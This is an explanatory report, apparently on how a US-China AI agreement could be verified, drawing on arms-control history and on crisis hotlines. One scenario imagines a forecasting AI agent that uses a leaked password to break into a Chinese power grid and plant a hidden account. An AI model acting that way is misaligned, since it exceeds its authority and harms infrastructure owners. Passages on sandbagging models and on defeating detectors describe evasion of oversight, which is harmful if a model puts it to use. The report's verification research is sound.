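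A government can hide a data center by disguising it as another kind of building or putting it underground. It could also try putting one underwater, although *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls it unclear whether anyone could do this on the scale needed to train the most advanced models. Baker and colleagues add that few companies have built an underwater data center, so intelligence services would know where to look for informants. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think a verifier could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 chips, or even 100,000, though the larger one would be difficult to hide.

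### Declarations and inspections

Because outside observation misses so much, most proposals require each country to declare its chips and data centers. This is practical because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. An agreement could require every new AI chip to be registered at the factory and tracked to a declared data center. No international register of this kind exists, but Ansari thinks engineers could build one without new research.

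The register could include a check of each chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version of this system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check could fail if someone extracted the chip's secret key and used it to answer from another machine.

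Older chips are harder to account for. The research organization Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the others but would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. By the earlier calculation, a thousandth of those missing chips could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ operations in a month.

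Governments could first try out verification methods on chip exports, where sellers already have to worry about who ends up with the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections in which an auditor directs a live tour of a data center, and rates the method as relatively established. The same checks could later help verify compliance with a wider AI agreement.

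Visiting inspectors can count the chips and compare them with the register. They can also look for rooms that are missing from the building's plans, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear sites. Neither check requires new technology. But a chip looks the same whether it is running a banned program or a permitted one, and an operator who knows that inspectors are coming can stop the banned work until they leave. Visits at short notice make that harder, and sealed cameras can show whether anyone moves the chips between visits.

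Inspection works much better if the rule requires the chips to be off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, since an operator can cut the power to a whole data center from one point and inspectors can confirm that it stays off. That would suit a temporary halt in a crisis, but few governments would accept it as the normal way to enforce a cap.

### Monitoring chips while they work

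A verifier could learn what running chips are doing from the chips themselves, the network that connects them, or sensors that measure their power supply.

Chips can keep the most detailed records. A feature called secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved basic software, and that software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job it does. Some leading AI chips already have such features, but companies designed them to protect customers' data from ordinary hackers. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security chips, according to Baker and colleagues, and a government trying to break its own chips would have far more money and time. China or the United States would also have to trust features designed by a company from the other country.

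The second option is to record network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier compute and timestamp hashes of all traffic in and out of a data center. A hash is a short code that changes completely if the data changes. The operator keeps the data. If the verifier later asks about a particular day, the operator has to produce data that matches the hashes and show that the declared work accounts for it. The method depends on capturing all the traffic, so a hidden cable could defeat it.

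Sensors can be simpler, and they work with chips that have no security features. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. He trained a detection program to recognise permitted work and flag everything else. On the test day he hid 188 short bursts of training among permitted work. The program found all of them, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of banned training, and one caught only 43 per cent of training that used a disguise its examples did not include.

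The detector could perform much worse in a larger test. Kimpson used one chip and a very small model, and his hypothetical cheat did not adapt to the detector. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 an hour, so the verifier would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on any of them.

Kimpson also found a way to defeat the detector. The verifier has to record examples of permitted work on the operator's own chips, and the operator could secretly run some training during the recording. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm level, the detector missed every instance of one kind of disguised training. It still caught ordinary training, so it would have passed a simple test.

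### Re-running training and testing models

A verifier can also check a declared training run by repeating parts of it, as the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. In Ansari's summary, software on the chips regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and stores a hash of it. The developer later hands over the code and data for one stretch of training. The verifier repeats that stretch from its starting snapshot and checks whether the result matches the snapshot at the end.

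A verifier can repeat randomly chosen stretches of a declared training run to catch a developer who has declared a harmless run as cover for something else. If a run has 100 stretches and the developer has invented 10 of them, repeating 5 would expose the deception 42 per cent of the time. Repeating 25 would raise this to 95 per cent, but would take a quarter as much compute as the original run.

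The method is not ready for use between governments. Two runs of the same training rarely give exactly the same result, so the verifier has to accept near matches, and a skilled cheat may be able to invent snapshots that pass. The verifier also needs a computer that both governments trust, because the developer will not want to send its model to a rival's computer. Protecting such secrets is a problem for every kind of inspection.

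Testing a model shows what it can do, whatever its developer declared about its training. Companies and government institutes already run such tests, but mostly with developers who want to cooperate. A developer that wanted to deceive a verifier could train its model to pass the tests it expected, or to hide an ability during testing, which researchers call sandbagging. The verifier can make this harder by keeping its questions secret. The developer could also submit a safer version than the one it uses, so the verifier needs to compare a hash of the tested model with a hash of the one in use.

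A recent trial suggests that a tester and a developer can both keep their secrets. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic demonstrated a system in which each side inspected the testing code before it ran on private data from both. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks this approach could work on a large scale today for commercial models, but he would not rely on the current technology if the United States or China were determined to break it.

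### Interviews and whistleblowers

All the technical methods are easier to defeat with help from staff, but each person who helps might reveal the violation. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing a violation, the chance of at least one doing so would be 94 per cent. If a government gave the work to 20 carefully chosen people, the chance would fall to 18 per cent.

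The assumption that employees act independently is optimistic, because in a country that punishes leaks harshly, everyone may stay silent for the same reason. An agreement could give employees regular private meetings with inspectors, so that nobody stood out by asking for one, and could offer rewards or anonymity. Inspectors could also interview staff who do not want to reveal anything and look for contradictions in their answers. Governments have used both methods in other fields and could start using them for AI soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to hide a program. Harack and colleagues think these methods could be politically useful, alone or combined with others, but that security problems and possible unreliability make them less suitable as the foundation of an agreement. Both methods may also become less useful if AI systems do more of the work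 of building AI, since fewer people would then know about a violation.

### What a random sample can find

Inspectors could not examine every chip in a large country, but they could check a random sample. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and used 1 per cent of them in a banned training run. The chance that a sample of 300 chips includes none of those used in the run is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 per cent, so inspectors would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. That chance would be almost the same if the country declared a million chips, because it depends on the share of chips used in the run and hardly at all on the total.

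| Share of declared chips used in the banned run | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | Almost 100 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 95 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 26 per cent | 2,995 |
| None, because the run used undeclared chips | 0 | No number is enough |

The calculation assumes that the operator can't predict which chips the inspectors will choose, and that the log of any chip used in a violation always records that use. If the operator falsified half of those chips' logs, the chance of detecting the violation with 300 checks would fall from 95 to 78 per cent. If it falsified all of them, the chance would be zero. Shavit's scheme relies on hashes that leave the chip during the work, which makes it harder to rewrite the record later.

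This kind of inspection also assumes that the country has declared all its chips. If the country moves 1,000 chips to a secret site and trains the banned model there, the inspectors will find nothing wrong with the rest, even if they check every one. Their report would be accurate but might still mislead the rival government into thinking the country was complying.

Baker and colleagues conclude that a government that wants to cheat will choose the method with the lowest risk of discovery. If inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding a banned run on declared chips but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a secret site, their chance of catching a careful cheat is about 20 per cent. Checking 3,000 declared chips instead of 300 would not improve that chance, but recruiting informants might. If 20 people worked at the secret site and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of talking,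 the chance of discovery would rise to about 35 per cent.

### How soon the methods could be ready

Researchers broadly agree that governments cannot yet verify a limit on AI training with much confidence. Harack and colleagues think five years of serious effort would make rules for data centers verifiable, even allowing for some setbacks, such as developers learning to train large models across many small sites. Ansari is more worried about timing, because the methods a treaty would need most, such as built-in compute meters and proof of training, are the least developed and depend on chip production staying concentrated.

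The sharpest difference concerns equipment outside the chips. Harack and colleagues suggest that companies could design, build and install it in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues point out that manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware that connects the chips to capture all the traffic between them, and that precise monitoring might need one device per chip, or millions in total. Both may be right, because a simple monitor at the edge of a data center is much easier to build than one that captures all the traffic inside. Harack and colleagues also say that the cost and difficulty of large-scale network monitoring remain uncertain.

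New chips would take longer. Ansari quotes an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough were in use, or five and a half to eight years in total. Replacing existing chips early would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

There is a similar disagreement about the security features that chips already have. Harack thinks they are good enough to start with, while Ansari notes that the current versions do not support work that runs on many chips at once, as all large training runs do. The features could therefore help with testing a finished model sooner than with checking how a developer trained it.

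These estimates are mostly expert judgments. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists and reviewed the literature, but their report had not yet been formally peer reviewed. No government has tried to cheat a full system of this kind. The estimates also assume, explicitly in Scher and Thiergart's case, that governments want verification to work. If they don't, a technically ready method could remain unused for decades.

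Violating an agreement becomes easier over time as chips and training methods improve. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one that is six months behind. At the start, the second country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, which gives the leader time to discover the work and respond. But both countries keep adding compute during the pause, and after two years the second country could catch up in less than six months. The leader therefore needs closer monitoring to deter cheating, and after about 19 months in Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the two countries would never agree to a pause.

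Gan chose these numbers for illustration, and they are a poor guide to how long a real pause would last. Even a pause several times as long as Gan's could end before new chips were in general use if the governments ordered them only after reaching an agreement. An early agreement would have to rely on satellites, declarations, inspectors and informants, which could reveal a violation in a very large data center but could easily miss one on a thousand hidden chips.

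## Who sees the evidence of compliance

Most verification methods reveal more than whether a state kept the rule. An inspector counting chips also sees the guards, the cooling plant and the cables. A government that is complying may still refuse such visits because of what else they would reveal. Whether it accepts them depends on how narrow the evidence is, who receives it and what happens when it looks suspicious.

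### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models two states, one of which can arm in secret while the other monitors it. An agreement can work only if monitoring catches cheating often enough to deter it, but does not reveal so much that the monitoring state does best by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it has learned.

Suppose the inspected state would gain 30 from a violation that stayed secret and lose 50 from one that inspectors found. It will comply if the chance of discovery is at least 37.5 per cent. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 20 to the inspecting state. The table shows what happens if inspections that add 10 percentage points to the chance of discovery also yield military secrets worth 4 or 8.

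| Secrets gained per 10 points of detection | Lowest chance of discovery that deters cheating | Highest chance the inspected state can safely allow | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5 per cent | 50 per cent | Possible |
| 8 | 37.5 per cent | 25 per cent | Impossible |

The temptation to cheat is the same in both rows. If inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, the states could make them as thorough as necessary, and Coe and Vaynman prove that some agreement would always be possible in that case.

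Their clearest case is Iraq. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government thought the United States would use them to overthrow it. That fear had some basis. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. The obstruction helped convince Washington that Iraq was hiding weapons and contributed to the war of 2003.

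Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without them. The great powers managed to limit only large warships, which spies could count.

Domestic opposition also blocks agreements. Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks are hard to satisfy mainly because inspections strict enough for them would reveal too much, though hawks who want no agreement would object to any inspections. In a later book, Vaynman argues that a change of leader or social unrest can lead rivals to take a calculated risk on intensive verification, so the obstacle is not always permanent.

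The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets is worst when the banned activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and when the site holds other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that inspectors need more access when they cannot easily tell a technology's civilian and military uses apart, and that this access exposes more when the technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy. AI has both problems. China also keeps more information about its economy and armed forces secret than the United States does, so inspections there could reveal more new information.

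### Weights, chip locations and test results

A rival that copies a model's weights can use the model and remove its safeguards. Comparing hashes lets a verifier confirm which model is in use without seeing the weights. But finding out what the model can do requires somebody to run it, which again risks exposing the weights.

Satellites can already find the largest data centers, so declaring their coordinates gives away little. A full list, with smaller sites and the number of chips at each, would help a rival choose targets and estimate how much computing power the country could use in a war. A government could instead hand over a list of hashes, one for each site's entry. The verifier would pick some at random, and the government would reveal only those entries.

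The government would have to add random characters to each entry before hashing it, or the rival could hash likely coordinates until one matched. Sealing the list stops the government from changing an entry after the verifier picks it. Like any check of declared sites, though, it cannot reveal a site that the government left off the list.

A pass or fail result reveals less than a test score, but a verifier can combine several results to estimate the score. If the verifier can repeat a test and choose the threshold each time, ten results are enough to place the score in one of 1,024 bands. An agreement would therefore have to fix the threshold and limit the number of tests.

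Tests can also expose the tester's secrets, since questions about designing a pathogen can reveal what the tester's scientists know. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, Dong expects governments to keep arguing about where test data comes from even if they can run checks without exposing model weights.

### How to prove compliance and little else

Nuclear scientists have worked for decades on how to verify a warhead without revealing its design. A warhead's radiation can identify it, but a detailed measurement of that radiation also reveals the design. An information barrier is a sealed device that takes the measurement, analyzes it and shows only a green or red light. The owner has to trust that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector has to trust that the owner has not rigged the light.

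Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes two information barriers for inspecting warheads. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and TRIS uses custom hardware for a single comparison. Cankaya also writes that three decades of work on electronics that both sides could trust has succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. No treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to count warheads.

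Physicists at Princeton found a way to avoid most of the electronics. The owner secretly loads each radiation detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. If the warhead would add 300 to one detector and 450 to another, the owner loads them with 700 and 550. Both should then read 1,000. From this the inspector learns that the object matches a reference warhead, but not how much radiation came from it. The physicists demonstrated the method on metal cubes in 2016. Inspectors would still need to know that the reference object was a real warhead.

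Confidential computing applies a similar idea to software. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts data in memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used one to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. The enclave gave both sides a signed hash of its software, which they were to check before sending in the weights and the questions. The test kept the questions hidden from Google and the weights hidden from the testers.

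The testers had to trust Google a good deal, because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. They also accepted that they could not inspect some of Google's code. Both sides trusted that Intel and Nvidia had made secure chips. Companies under the same legal system may accept such terms, but rival governments probably would not.

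The 2024 demonstration by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic protected much less. According to Trask and colleagues, it tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. Their own test used one Nvidia H100 chip, and they list clusters of chips as future work. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of four AI vendors offered this kind of protection on Nvidia's chips through their ordinary model services.

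A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The developer commits to a set of weights, runs the model and produces a proof that those weights generated the output. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the weights, but still has to know that the developer is using the committed model. Most current systems also require the developer to publish the model's architecture.

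These proofs used to take a long time to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, and that checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. The paper proposes a much faster method, but each proof includes some of the model's weights, so repeated checks would gradually reveal the model.

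Newer systems are faster. *Sable* (2026) cites FlashProve, which takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter per token on an H100 and still hides the weights. At that rate, proving 1,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about a minute, and 300 random checks of that size would take less than five hours. The comparison is rough because the developers of these systems use different hardware and prove slightly different things.

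Training is harder to verify. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proof times of 16 to 131 seconds for 512 tokens of training, on models of up to 13 billion parameters. A run on a trillion tokens contains about two billion pieces of that size, so a verifier could check only a tiny sample. Cankaya adds that these proofs use whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions in ways that depend on how they divide the work. Proving exactly what the chips did is still unsolved.

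For now, Cankaya would use a small cluster inside the inspected data center. The inspected state, the verifier and a third party would each supply a computer built from different parts. The inspected state would load the records that the verifier had chosen, and all three computers would repeat the work. Output would leave the room only if their results matched. Both governments could monitor the outgoing cable through a splitter made of fused glass fibers, which is simple enough to check under a microscope.

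Each government would then have to trust its own computer, the guards and the simple optical parts. The verifier's computer would still handle the rival's secrets unencrypted, so a leak of even a few bits could matter. Each deliberate failure could reveal one bit, which is why Cankaya wants a limit on faults.

This design is the least tested of the four. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed trusted clusters as something that still had to be built. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot to repeat AI work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. It gives no results for either. By late 2026, a secure enclave had protected a company's model and a tester's questions at the same time, but only for parties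 willing to trust the same suppliers.

### Who receives the data

Arms control arrangements differ in who gathers the evidence of compliance. The Standing Consultative Commission, which handled disputes under the 1972 US-Soviet strategic arms agreements, had no inspectors, and the two governments brought evidence from their own satellites. New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, had a similar commission but also allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) employ their own inspectors.

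| Body | Who receives the data | Confidentiality rule | Where a dispute can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | The two governments | Proceedings "shall be conducted in private" | No further body |
| New START commission | The two governments | Inspection data may be published "following agreement thereon" | No further body |
| IAEA | The agency's staff, and its board when necessary | "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" | The board, then the UN Security Council |
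| OPCW | Its staff; members also receive some declarations | Inspections "in the least intrusive manner possible" | Its council and member states, then the UN in grave cases |

Under the two bilateral arrangements, the rival received everything, and the rules controlled only what the public could learn. That worked for missiles because knowing where a silo is does not help a rival build one. AI secrets are easier to copy, so a government might prefer to give raw data to an international staff and let its rival see only the conclusions. But the staff would come from countries with their own intelligence services, and Iraq's experience showed the risk in that.

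The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model for limiting what even inspectors see. When another member requests an inspection, the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. Inspectors under an AI agreement could similarly learn whether a listed model had run on a cluster without learning what else had run there.

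An AI agreement could also combine the two approaches, with the rival government holding the hashes and receiving yes-or-no results while a small joint staff handled the underlying records. Each government would have to decide which of its offices received the results. Asia Society notes that a US executive order of June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but that participation was voluntary and several agencies were competing to lead it.

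### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defenses allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar in the interior could help direct a defense of the whole territory. This one was hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia.

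The United States asked about the radar privately, including in the Standing Consultative Commission. Soviet officials answered that it would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. In January 1984, in a report that Congress had requested, President Ronald Reagan said publicly that the radar was almost certainly a violation. A year later he called it a violation without qualification.

The Soviet Union denied for years that its radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its own radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1987 it let a group of American congressmen visit the unfinished site. They concluded that the radar was poorly suited to directing missile defenses, which had been Washington's most serious suspicion, but its location still violated the treaty. Moscow soon suspended construction.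 In 1988 the Reagan administration said it would sign no new treaty on strategic arms until the dispute was resolved.

In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the US secretary of state that the Soviet Union would dismantle its radar near Krasnoyarsk. The next month he admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and said that the leadership had needed years to learn the truth. Soviet insiders later wrote that the military had chosen the site because building there was cheaper than building in the far north.

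Public pressure probably helped, because it made the radar an obstacle to agreements that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, wanted. But the admission took almost six years and a new leader who had not approved the project. Private questions had little time to work before Reagan's report, so the case doesn't show that continuing to ask privately would have failed. A public denial may also have made a later admission more embarrassing.

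Confidential questions worked better when the other side could easily change what it was doing. In 1975 the United States complained in the commission that the Soviet Union was using an air-defense radar during missile tests, possibly in violation of the treaty. Moscow denied a violation, but the activity soon stopped. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that hid American missile silos from its satellites, and Washington changed how it used them. The American public learned about these exchanges in 1978, when the Carter administration published a summary.

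Private questions help only if the officials answering them know the facts. If Shevardnadze was right, the Soviet diplomats may have believed what they said. An AI company or a military unit could mislead its own government in the same way, so even a sincere denial from Beijing or Washington would be weak evidence of compliance.

It is much easier to prove that a radar exists than that a training run took place. Anyone with a satellite could see the Soviet radar, and the Soviet Union could not hide it after the first question. A private question about a training run could prompt the violator to delete the records, so the verifier should hold hashes of those records before it asks.

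### From a private question to a public finding

False alarms are another reason to begin in private. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 checks involve a real violation, and that the monitoring system catches 90 per cent of violations but also raises an alarm in 2 per cent of innocent cases. In 1,000 checks it will raise about 24 alarms, of which only 18 per cent will be real, so a government that went public after the first alarm would usually be making a false accusation. If the verifier repeats the check after each alarm with an equally accurate but independent method, 91 per cent of the alarms that remain will be real.

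Cankaya recommends that rivals agree in advance on how they will disclose more as an investigation goes on. One such procedure could work as follows:

1. One government sends a confidential question to a named office in the other, which has 10 days to reply. The chemical weapons convention sets the same deadline when one member asks another to explain a suspicious matter.
2. If the reply does not resolve the question, the two governments have 30 days to repeat the check by another method and open more of the records inside the joint cluster.
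3. A panel that both governments appointed in advance then has 30 days to send a confidential finding to both leaders, selected legislators and affected allies.
4. If the dispute continues, the governments announce which rule it concerns but publish no technical evidence.
5. After another 30 days, either government may publish the panel's finding, along with the other's reply and whatever evidence will not expose secrets.

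At the first two steps, a government can correct an error or stop a minor violation without public humiliation. But a violator that stalled throughout would gain 100 days, and by the calculation in the previous section, 10,000 chips need only 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. The agreement should therefore require the suspect chips to be switched off from the second step onward. Inspectors can confirm that the chips are off without learning what they were used for. An innocent operator would lose money, so the government that asked the question might have to pay compensation if the panel found no violation.

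Critics of arms control doubt that governments would reach the last step. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington usually avoids confronting violators in order to protect the arms control process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Krasnoyarsk fits only the second half of this description, because the Reagan administration stayed in the treaty but accused Moscow within months.

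Governments have other reasons to keep evidence of cheating secret. Coe and Vaynman point out that revealing it can make other states less willing to comply, or make future cheating harder to detect. If Washington published an intercepted message about a secret data center, Beijing would learn which of its communications were insecure.

Fixed deadlines address part of the objection, because a government would not need its rival's consent to move to the next step. The panel could also publish how many questions were raised, settled and still open each year. Voters would then know that a dispute existed, even if they could not judge it. But the count would be misleading if both governments agreed to call a question settled to protect a summit. The panel should therefore decide when to close a case and let legislators read the file.

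A published finding may not restore compliance. In January 2023 the United States publicly reported that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections and a meeting of the treaty's commission. Russia suspended its participation the next month, during its war in Ukraine, and the inspections never resumed. Congress and American allies did learn from the finding that the United States could no longer fully verify Russia's compliance. Most of them would not have seen a confidential report.

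## Private warnings during an AI incident

A government can wait 10 days for an answer about a suspicious training run, but it needs one sooner if a rival's AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) is inside its power network. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A private warning could prevent that mistake if it arrives early and includes information the receiver can check.

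### How a malfunction can look like an attack

Investigators of a break-in can see what an AI agent did but not what its owner told it to do. An agent only trying to collect data may guess passwords, copy a map of the network and create an account so it can return. A military unit preparing for sabotage would do the same things, and governments have reason to expect sabotage. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) describes American allegations that Chinese groups have planted malicious software in US power, water and transport systems.

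*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) points out that machines can cause similar confusion at sea. If an American military drone lost contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, Washington would want to tell the Chinese military that the drone's actions were unintended. In another scenario, an AI system from a third country tries to get into critical infrastructure, and Washington and Beijing have only minutes to respond together.

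Retaliation makes an AI accident more dangerous. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* notes that if a government responds with its own AI-enabled weapons, those weapons could fail too.

A warning should therefore cover four things:

- What happened, including when it began and what the sender still doesn't know.
- Which systems are involved: the model, the servers it runs on, and the addresses and accounts it used.
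- What the sender is doing about it, and by when.
- What evidence will follow, such as the agent's instructions and a log of its commands.

The most valuable details in a warning are those the receiver can check without trusting the sender. If Washington tells Beijing that a laboratory will shut down its agent at 4 p.m., Chinese engineers can check whether the agent's connection ends then.

### An agent in the power grid

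Suppose an American laboratory asks an AI agent to forecast electricity demand in East Asia. The agent finds a leaked password, enters a Chinese grid company's network, copies a diagram of its substations and creates a hidden account. The power stays on, but the company's engineers find the account and trace it to a rented server in the United States. Neither the laboratory nor the US government has noticed the intrusion.

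| Step | Beijing calls in confidence | Beijing accuses Washington in public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 p.m.: first contact | Beijing gives the server's address and asks who controls it. The American duty officer doesn't know, and says so. | Washington has never heard of the agent and denies any American involvement. |
| 4 p.m.: containment | Washington traces the laboratory and announces the shutdown time to Beijing. Chinese engineers see the connection end on schedule. | The laboratory recognizes its agent from the news and stops it, but its lawyers advise silence. Beijing suspects that the attackers are covering their tracks. |
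| Next day: evidence | The laboratory hands over its instructions and log, and the engineers compare them with their own records. | Washington must withdraw its denial before it can offer the log, and Beijing must soften its accusation to accept it. |
| Third day: response | Beijing can close the case or ask for more, and nobody at home expects it to retaliate. | Commentators demand firmness. Beijing may break into an American utility in reply. |
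| Two weeks later: disclosure | The governments publish a joint account. | People have known of the break-in from the start but have heard two contradictory stories about it. |

The laboratory has the same log in both cases, but after a public accusation both governments have already taken positions inconsistent with it. One advantage of the accusation is that every other grid company learns within the hour to look for the same intruder. The private call could also fail if Washington said nothing for two days, because Beijing might conclude that it was stalling and make a harsher accusation than it would have made at first.

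The case is much harder if an American intelligence agency is secretly in the same network. The laboratory's log would be accurate, but Washington could not truthfully promise that no other Americans were in the network. The official taking the call might not know about the agency's operation, just as Soviet diplomats may not have known the truth about the radar at Krasnoyarsk.

### The hotline and the rules at sea

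During the Cuban missile crisis, the US government took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened that August. It used teleprinters instead of telephones because written messages gave leaders time to think and translators time to be accurate. Operators at both ends sent test messages every hour.

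American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbors. They exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, and the US Navy sent aircraft toward it. Soviet crews nearby could have mistaken this for American intervention in the war. President Johnson told Kosygin, the Soviet premier, about the attack, named the carrier the aircraft came from, and said they were going only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message on to Egypt.

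Johnson's message covered most of what a warning about an AI incident would need, and the Soviet navy could watch where the aircraft went. Nobody can show that the message prevented a clash, since Moscow might have worked out the explanation without it. Leaders could also use the hotline to send threats quickly. Two days later, Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast.

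The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with smaller dangers, such as collisions between American and Soviet ships that shadowed each other too closely, and mock attacks on ships by aircraft. The agreement banned simulated attacks, gave captains signals to show what they were about to do, and had the two navies exchange complaints through their attachés. Naval officers also met every year to review what had gone wrong.

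American officials counted more than 100 serious incidents a year with the Soviet navy in the late 1960s, before the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and about 40 a year by the early 1980s. Better relations can't explain all of this decline, because relations were very poor in the early 1980s. But the agreement did not stop deliberate acts. In 1988 two Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over whether the Americans had a right to sail there.

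### The call that nobody answered

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link. Kimmel recounts that the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defense ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

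According to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, China did not answer American hotline calls after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001.

In 1967, the Moscow hotline led to the people who made the decisions, and Kosygin could reply to Johnson himself. China's defense minister, by contrast, does not command its forces, which answer to a commission that Xi chairs. The minister would probably have needed approval from above before saying anything useful to Austin.

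The two sides also had little practice, whereas Soviet and American operators tested their link every hour and their navies had agreed signals and a yearly meeting. Elmgren and Koh note that a call on the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice, which makes it better suited to scheduled conversations than to emergencies.

But better procedures would not have helped if Beijing preferred silence, as its ministry's explanation suggests it did. In 1967 neither superpower wanted to be drawn into its allies' war, but in 2023 China saw itself as the injured party, and refusing the call was a way to show anger. Some Chinese officials have also objected that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate near China, comparing them to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed.

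Beijing might have more reason to answer a call during an AI incident, since a runaway agent could still be doing damage in China. Elmgren and Koh think the best safeguard is for both governments to feel roughly equally at risk, so that neither can use the channel to extract concessions. They would also house the channel in civilian agencies, because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts first. In 2024, however, China-US Focus called an AI hotline "of questionable value" given how earlier crisis lines had fared.

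### What Washington and Beijing have settled

The United States and China announced an AI incident channel after Xi's state visit in September 2026, along with an AI dialogue and other agreements. Their announcements appear in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording. Washington announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and Beijing used the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI", but neither government defined an incident.

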